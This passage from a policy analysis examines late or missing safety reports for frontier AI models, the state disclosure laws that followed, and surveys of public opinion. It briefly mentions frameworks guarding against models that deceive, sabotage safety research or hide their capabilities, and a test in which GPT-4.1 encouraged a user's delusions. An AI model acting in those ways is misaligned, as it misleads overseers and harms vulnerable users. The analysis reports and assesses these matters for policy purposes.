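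Even if GPT-4.1 was above the threshold, OpenAI could have complied with a very short document summarising the assessments it carried out under its own framework. If that framework called for no new tests on a model weaker than o3, a few sentences explaining why might have been enough. The law would have required roughly the paragraph that OpenAI's critics lacked, but not an account of how the model behaved with ordinary users.

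| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 25 March 2025 | 14 April 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
| Above 10²⁶ operations? | Not known | Not known | Not disclosed, but very probable |
| California SB 53 | Breach if above the threshold | Breach if above the threshold | Very probable breach |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Same |
| EU rules | Cannot be known | Cannot be known | Cannot be known |

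Whether the three releases would have complied with the European AI Act is unknown, because a missing public report would not in itself have broken the Act and nobody can say what the companies would have sent to the AI Office. Grok 4 came out 24 days before the European duties began, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The test gives no firm answer for two of the three releases, which is a defect in the state laws. Without compute figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company that publishes nothing is breaking the law or falls outside it. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes needed to the definitions, considering whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. New York's public list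 of registered developers will show which companies are covered, but not which models. Requiring companies to state which of their models exceed the threshold would be a simple fix.

### Whether the criticism led to the laws

California's effort to regulate frontier AI began before the disputes of 2025. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 before any of the three releases, and according to AGORA, Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, eleven weeks before Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro.

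Legislators added the duty to publish reports later, however. The state Senate had already approved an earlier version of the bill by 37 votes to none, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A later analysis for the California Legislature lists transparency reports among the changes made in the Assembly, in a version dated 5 September 2025. By then all three disputes were public, and the UK parliamentarians had published their letter a week earlier.

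In the final law, the legislators found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. They did not name a company, but Google, OpenAI and xAI had each provided an obvious example that year. New York's act includes nearly the same sentence.

Thomas Woodside, who had complained in April about how little Google's first card contained, worked at the Secure AI Project. It was one of three organisations that sponsored SB 53, along with Encode and Economic Security California Action.

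The official explanation instead credits Newsom's working group, whose final report came out in June 2025. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' statement *Edly-Allen's Landmark AI Safety Law to Address Catastrophic Risks*, the bill's author, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, spoke of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" and did not mention companies that had failed to publish safety reports. California would probably have passed some AI transparency law without the criticism, but the missing reports provided evidence that voluntary disclosure was unreliable when legislators were deciding whether to make it compulsory.

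### The first accusation under SB 53

The first public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had published a safety report this time, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, in which it treated a model as "High" capability in cybersecurity for the first time.

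The Midas Project accused OpenAI of not following its own framework, which requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cyber capability from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. According to Fortune, the company said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report.

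Ambiguity is only a partial defence under SB 53. The law excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. OpenAI clarified its meaning in a system card, which is not enough if the clarification materially changed the framework, because the company must then publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the sentence in the card only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI did nothing wrong.

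The facts about the model are also open to dispute. OpenAI wrote in the same system card that GPT-5.3-Codex could take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution", which sounds much like long-range autonomy. But it also wrote that users could steer the model while it worked, and a model that needs steering is less autonomous than one that can run alone for days.

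California's attorney general appears to have taken no public action since. Nobody else can sue, so a watchdog's complaint can lead to a lawsuit only if that office pursues it, and the dispute over OpenAI's wording may never reach a court.

xAI's card for Grok 4.20, dated 7 April 2026, raises a simpler question. SB 53 was already in force, yet the company noted in the card that the model was available in its apps. If Grok 4.20 was a new or substantially modified frontier model, and xAI had not published the required information earlier in some other form, the card came too late. That is the same fault for which critics had attacked Grok 4, and by 2026 it was potentially illegal. xAI might answer that the earlier access was a test release, which is the argument Google could have made about Gemini.

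### Whether disclosure should be compulsory

What happened in 2025 is the best argument for a legal duty to publish safety reports. Google, OpenAI and xAI had all signed the Seoul commitments, but each published late or not at all, giving different reasons or none. A legal deadline rules out most of those reasons. It also reduces the advantage a company gains over its competitors by withholding information that they disclose.

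A second, less obvious strength of SB 53 is that it makes companies follow their own frameworks, which turns a voluntary promise into something the state can enforce. The Midas Project could therefore allege a breach of law over a safeguard that no legislator had written. The drawback is that a more specific framework is easier to break, so lawyers will advise vaguer wording. xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty was open to criticism because it was a number, and a company drafting a framework today might prefer to leave the number out. New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" may help a little.

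Cost is a weak objection to requiring transparency reports, though opponents of such laws usually raise it first. The large companies already write model cards, which the laws accept, and developers with revenue below $500 million must provide only a list of basic facts. Audits will be more expensive. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

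A more serious concern is that companies could comply with the laws while disclosing very little. The states require "summaries" without specifying how much they must contain. xAI's statement in July 2026 that Grok 4.5's biological knowledge was "sub-threshold" might well qualify as a summary of a result, although it gives readers very little information. A company that now publishes 200 pages could cut that to ten and still truthfully say it complies. There is little sign of this so far at Anthropic, whose 2026 cards run to hundreds of pages. Criticism from researchers and journalists remains the main pressure on companies to publish more than the minimum.

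One safety report published on the day of release can satisfy California, New York and Illinois, provided that the risk summaries are also machine-readable. A further objection, that developers will face conflicting state rules, was reasonable in June 2025, when New York's legislature passed a bill with its own definitions and much larger fines. It is much weaker now that New York has adopted most of California's text and Illinois has followed. Latham & Watkins advises that companies already complying with the other two laws should need only modest adjustments for Illinois before the audits begin. The remaining conflicts concern other duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, which developers must do within 15 days in California but within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

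Companies' views of regulation have shifted and have not always matched their conduct. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. After the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, but less than a year later his company released Grok 4 without a safety report. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and OpenAI told Fortune in February 2026 that it was confident it had complied with that law.

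The federal government still favours voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. On 29 September, he and six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and it carries no fines for companies that break it. The accord does not replace the state laws, so a large developer that releases a new frontier model in California must still publish a report on the day of release.

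## What the reactions show about public expectations

The new state laws treat information about a powerful model's risks as something the public should have. It is less clear whether the public expects it, because most of the people who complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 worked on AI, wrote about it or campaigned on it. The best direct evidence is *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll by the survey company Verasight. It found that in June 2026, 89% of US adults supported making AI companies publish their safety test results. But Verasight did not ask how soon or in how much detail companies should publish, the points on which Google and its critics disagreed.

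### Predicting a report and being owed one

An expectation can be a prediction or a demand. Someone may predict that an AI company will release a model without a safety report and still believe that it should publish one.

Critics in 2025 expressed both predictions about what companies would do and standards for what they should do. Kevin Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that the late reports were "particularly disappointing" because the companies had volunteered to produce them, which suggests that he had expected the companies to do better. Sandra Wachter, who was more pessimistic, thought that pressure to be first had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. She still held that responsible research means being transparent about what a system can do.

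Much of the public seems to trust AI companies little and expect a lot from them. Stone's *The UK AI Compass* (2026) reports a survey in which only 10% of UK adults preferred to "trust companies to innovate responsibly", while 85% wanted strong laws. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports in *Great (public) expectations* (2025) that 51% of UK adults do not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, found "low to middling" trust in the companies' ability to govern themselves.

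These findings concern trust in general and don't show how many people predicted that Google or xAI would publish a safety report. Most people had probably never thought about it, but those who trusted the companies so little would hardly have been surprised when a report wasn't published.

That lack of surprise does not amount to consent, because people will come to predict late reports if companies publish late often enough. A company could then claim that nobody expected anything else. OpenAI's slow report on GPT-4o made Google's delay the following year more predictable without helping to justify it.

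### Who reacted

Safety researchers and policy specialists left the clearest record, because they posted their objections under their own names and gave reasons. But they were few, and several worked for competitors of the company they criticised. Their objections show what informed people thought a developer should do.

Journalists made the disputes public by asking the companies questions and reporting when they got no answer. Their coverage shows that editors considered the missing reports newsworthy, but a company that appears to break a promise is newsworthy whatever the promise was about. The coverage also overlapped with the campaign. PauseAI UK gave the parliamentarians' letter to TIME before publishing it, and the letter's complaint about government testing drew on Google's failure to answer *Fortune*. Counting the articles and the letter as separate signs of public concern would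 therefore exaggerate that concern.

People join groups such as PauseAI because they already worry about AI. A protest of about a hundred people shows that some care a great deal, but not how many others agree.

The letter is less representative than the signatures of elected politicians make it sound. Its 36 signatories at Westminster make up about 2.5% of the more than 1,450 members of the two Houses. Even if all 60 original signatories had sat there, the share would have been only about 4%. The other members didn't necessarily disagree, since many may never have considered the letter. But members of the Lords do not answer to voters, and the MPs signed after a campaign group's volunteers asked them to.

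Votes by American state legislators provide better evidence. No member of the Illinois House voted against that state's bill on safety reports. This is stronger evidence that voters didn't oppose the bill than that they wanted it, because politicians who face re-election rarely vote unanimously for something their voters dislike, but sometimes do so for bills their voters have never heard of.

There is very little evidence about paying customers. One customer, Reece, regretted the missing report on GPT-4.1. Organisations that buy AI systems may care more. Parker writes that public bodies repeatedly ask the Ada Lovelace Institute about the regulation, ethics and legality of newer frontier models, and that buyers cannot properly examine the models they are procuring. A good safety report would help these buyers, but Parker does not say that they ask for one.

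### From the critics' view to the public's

The case for reading public expectations into the criticism runs like this:

1. Researchers, journalists, campaigners and legislators criticised companies for late, thin or missing reports.
2. They did so because they believed that developers owe the public such reports.
3. The general public shares that belief.

The critics' reasons are hard to establish because at least four other motives could have produced the same complaints.

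Resentment of broken promises is the most important explanation for the criticism. Des Browne, the former defence secretary, warned in a statement accompanying the letter that treating the commitments as "optional" risked a dangerous race between companies. His objection would apply to a broken promise on almost any safety matter. But Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the same letter, told TIME that companies should "not involve the public in experimentation", which would apply even to a company that had promised nothing. Reece did not mention a promise either when he complained about GPT-4.1, which the voluntary commitments may not have covered. Broken promises probably made the criticism of Google much stronger without accounting for all of it.

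Researchers may also have been defending the norms of their profession. Samuel Marks, for example, judged xAI by the industry's usual practices, which few people outside it would know. Researchers could care about system cards the way scientists care about how journals report drug trials, which most patients never notice. This would explain the reactions of Marks and Boaz Barak well, but not the bishop's.

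Organised campaigning explains why so many politicians signed the same text on the same day. Bankston and Wachter spoke to *Fortune* in April, more than two months before PauseAI's protest, so campaigning can't explain their objections. Anger at a model's behaviour was a major factor only in the criticism of Grok 4.

Some critics believed that developers owe the public a safety report, and others had mixed or different reasons. Inferring the general public's views from those of the critics is the weakest part of the argument. The critics chose to speak up and knew far more about AI than most people do, so even a large number of complaints could not show what the average person thinks, which only surveys can measure.

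### Testing, regulation and publication in the surveys

Besides Verasight, two American organisations ran surveys in June 2026: the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and the AI Policy Institute, a polling group (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey from 2025. Two British surveys, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) and a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI (*2025 Poll Results*, 2025), took place before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table lists all the main surveys, newest first.

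| Survey | Date and sample | What it asked about | Result | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026, 1,320 US adults | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 68% "too little", 8% "too much" | Regulation |
| Verasight | June 2026, 1,690 US adults | Making companies publish safety test results | 89% support, 11% oppose | Publication |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% support, 13% oppose | Testing |
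| Stone | December 2025, 2,911 UK adults | Strong laws or trust in companies | 85% laws, 10% trust | Regulation |
| Parker | Late 2025, 1,928 UK adults | Mandatory safety testing | 82% support | Testing |
| Vigers and Lall | Spring 2025, US adults | Who should test AI systems before release | 72% independent experts, 48% government, 37% each company | Testing |
| ControlAI | 16–17 January 2025, 2,344 UK adults | Mandatory testing by the government's AI institute | 82% support | Testing |
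| Ada Lovelace Institute | October–November 2024, 3,513 UK residents | Powers for government or regulators, including access to developers' safety information | Over 75% "very important" | Regulation, including disclosure to officials |

Only Verasight asked about publishing test results. It asked how strongly people supported or opposed a rule that companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems". Some 55% strongly supported the rule and another 34% supported it. Support was similar among Democrats (90%) and Republicans (88%), according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Verasight's two pages give different end dates for the fieldwork, 19 and 29 June, but this doesn't affect the result.

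The question only partly matches the disputes of 2025. It covers a company's "most powerful" systems, so it does not show whether people wanted a report on a weaker model such as GPT-4.1. It also sets no deadline, so someone who supported the rule might have been content with Google's reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro however late they appeared. The survey was American, so it does not measure opinion in Britain, where parliamentarians invoked the public interest against Google.

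Verasight's results for this question include no "don't know" answers, which probably makes opinion look firmer than it is. When the company asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Many who supported publication had perhaps never considered it before. Their answers show that they like the idea when someone suggests it, but not that they were waiting for reports in 2025.

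Support for testing is much better documented. Besides the surveys in the table, *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that four in five UK adults wanted mandatory tests for AI-related harms before release. The Internet Watch Foundation, which campaigns against child sexual abuse material, commissioned that poll. *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (The Hill, 2026) reports that 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory tests and 17% preferred voluntary ones. In a University of Maryland survey, 79% of respondents supported a government test of AI programs that make decisions about people.

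A person can want a model tested without wanting to see the results. Someone who cared only about testing and believed Google's assurances about Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had no complaint. Most people apparently want more than a company's assurances, since Gallup found about twice as much support for tests by independent experts as for tests by each company. But an independent expert could report privately to the developer or a regulator. The European rules work much like this, and would largely satisfy the wish for official access that the Ada Lovelace Institute recorded.

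Public support for other kinds of openness does not establish that people expect safety reports either, because a company could provide that openness without publishing any results from dangerous-capability evaluations. Parker reports that 85% of UK adults backed transparency about AI's costs to society, including its effects on communities and the environment, and 82% about economic costs such as energy use. In a 2024 poll by the Center for Data Innovation, a majority in the UK wanted companies to disclose details of their models and training.

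The exact percentages deserve some caution because they depend heavily on wording. The AI Policy Institute asked about oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for federal national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Some sponsors also want stricter rules, so they have a reason to choose favourable questions. Stone's respondents, for example, had to choose between strong laws and trusting companies without more rules, with no option for modest rules.

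People also agree easily when a question mentions no drawback. In Verasight's survey, publication and independent review both got 89%, so the results don't show which people would choose if they could have only one. The surveys that did mention a drawback still found large majorities. Gallup's respondents chose safety rules by 80% to 9%, even if AI developed more slowly. In Parker's survey, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down".

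The surveys suggest that large majorities in Britain and the United States want someone to check powerful models, and that Americans overwhelmingly like the idea of published results. The British surveys of 2024 and January 2025 found demand for outside checks before the disputes began, so the critics did not create it. None of the surveys shows that the public wants a full report on the day of release.

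### Reading reports and trusting companies that publish them

People may support publication without intending to read a safety report. Few diners read a restaurant's full hygiene inspection, but many would object if the inspector kept it secret, because they rely on someone else to read it and warn them of problems. Verasight's question measures support for a rule but does not measure whether anyone would read the reports.

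It also leaves open whether publishing makes people trust a company more. In a loosely comparable survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, and 72% chose laws and regulation, 65% chose a right to appeal against AI systems' decisions about them, and 61% chose information about how those decisions were made. A system card might well reassure fewer people, because a model's score on a virology test is less personal than information about a decision on one's own loan.

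Verasight's survey is a little discouraging for companies that hope to earn trust by publishing safety reports. Anthropic's are among the longest in the industry, yet only 14% of Americans trusted the company more than the government to judge whether a model was safe, while 30% trusted the government more. But the question concerned a particular dispute between the two, most people had no opinion, and Anthropic might have done even worse without its reports.

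A safety report may also have little effect on trust. Only 9% of Verasight's respondents believed that the regulations AI companies propose are meant mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they mainly benefit the companies. People who see those proposals as self-serving may see a company's account of its own tests the same way. A report that includes bad results might seem more honest, or it might frighten people. An experiment could separate these effects by showing one group a product announcement, a second group the same announcement with a safety report, and a third group the announcement with a report checked by an outside tester, then comparing how much each group trusts the company.

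### What continued use can show

ChatGPT kept growing after the disputes of 2025, which is some evidence that the public did not really mind the missing reports, whatever people say in surveys. Answering a survey takes little effort, while giving up a useful product is a real sacrifice, and evidently few people made that sacrifice over GPT-4.1.

People's use of a model is poor evidence that they approve of its release without a safety report. Most users had probably never heard that GPT-4.1 lacked a system card, so they could not have objected. Many free users did not choose GPT-4.1 mini, because OpenAI switched them to it automatically.

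Leaving would also have done little to protect them. Someone who worries that a criminal might use a model to plan a cyberattack is no safer after cancelling her subscription, because the criminal can still use it. She can reasonably keep using the product and ask for a law. By contrast, a user who fears an everyday harm, such as false medical advice from a chatbot, can avoid it by not asking it medical questions.

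In surveys, frequent AI users still want more control over it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 63% of heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI that month. The difference is small, considering that heavy users have the most to lose if regulation makes the products worse.

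The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* found that even people with good personal experiences of AI worried about its effects on society. In the United States, Gallup reported in 2026 that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, even though young adults had adopted the technology.

Use can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety reports. Between early spring and summer 2026, the share of Annenberg's respondents who used AI almost every day dropped from 22% to 16%. It would be wrong to attribute that drop to the criticism made in 2025, or to treat ChatGPT's earlier growth as evidence that the public rejected that criticism.

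OpenAI's continued growth shows that leaving out a report did it no obvious commercial harm. Consumers are therefore unlikely to enforce disclosure by switching to another developer, even if most of them favour disclosure. Large customers could put more pressure on a developer by making a safety report a condition of a contract, since they negotiate terms and often have staff who could read one.

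### The car comparison

Wachter had compared AI models to cars and planes. Croft asked TIME's readers to imagine a carmaker inviting the public to experiment and report back "when the brakes don't work". Both appealed to the familiar rule that a company must show its product is safe before selling it, and that customers should not have to discover the faults themselves.

Parker's figure of 89% suggests that the rule is popular, but carmakers can follow it without giving customers a full technical account of their safety tests. In Britain and the European Union, an official authority has to approve a new type of car before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, but a regulator can test them and order a recall. Independent crash-test programmes also publish simple ratings that buyers can compare. Applying this standard to Gemini 2.5 Pro would require an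 outside authority with real power over the product, which is stricter than what the parliamentarians requested. It would not necessarily require a long report from Google.

Croft's version is also somewhat unfair to Google. Brakes that fail on the road are a basic defect the manufacturer should have found. There is no evidence that Google was relying on the public to find such dangerous faults. The comparison fits Grok 4 better, because xAI had to correct faults in the model's behaviour after launch.

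The comparison works best for harm to ordinary users. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, as GPT-4.1 did in tests, fails someone using it normally, much as faulty brakes fail a careful driver. The comparison works less well for weapons and cyberattacks, where the danger comes mainly from deliberate misuse. Nobody asks carmakers to prove that their cars could never be used as weapons, and society manages that risk with police and criminal law. But a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could do far more damage than any car.

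AI is also harder to test than cars. Engineers can crash identical cars into identical barriers and compare the results, but a general-purpose model has many uses, and no agreed set of tests covers them all. A pass mark for "safe" would be difficult to define, so AI users need more information than car buyers do. This is one reason to publish the evidence instead of a simple verdict.

A Gemini model released early is also easier to correct than a car released early, because Google can change or withdraw the model on its own servers for everyone at once, while a carmaker has to persuade owners to bring their vehicles in. A downloadable model such as Llama 4 is harder to correct than either.

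Croft doubted that companies were unable to publish a report on release day. He asked how much of Google's "huge investment in AI" went into public safety and how much into computing power. This is a better argument for prompt reports than the point about failing brakes, because a company that can afford to train a leading model can also afford to write up the tests it says it has already run.

Driverless cars are a closer parallel to an experimental AI model. California lets companies test unfinished driverless cars on public roads if they get a permit and report collisions. Under similar rules, Google could still have released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment in March 2025, but it would have needed a regulator's permission first and would have had to report serious failures as users found them.
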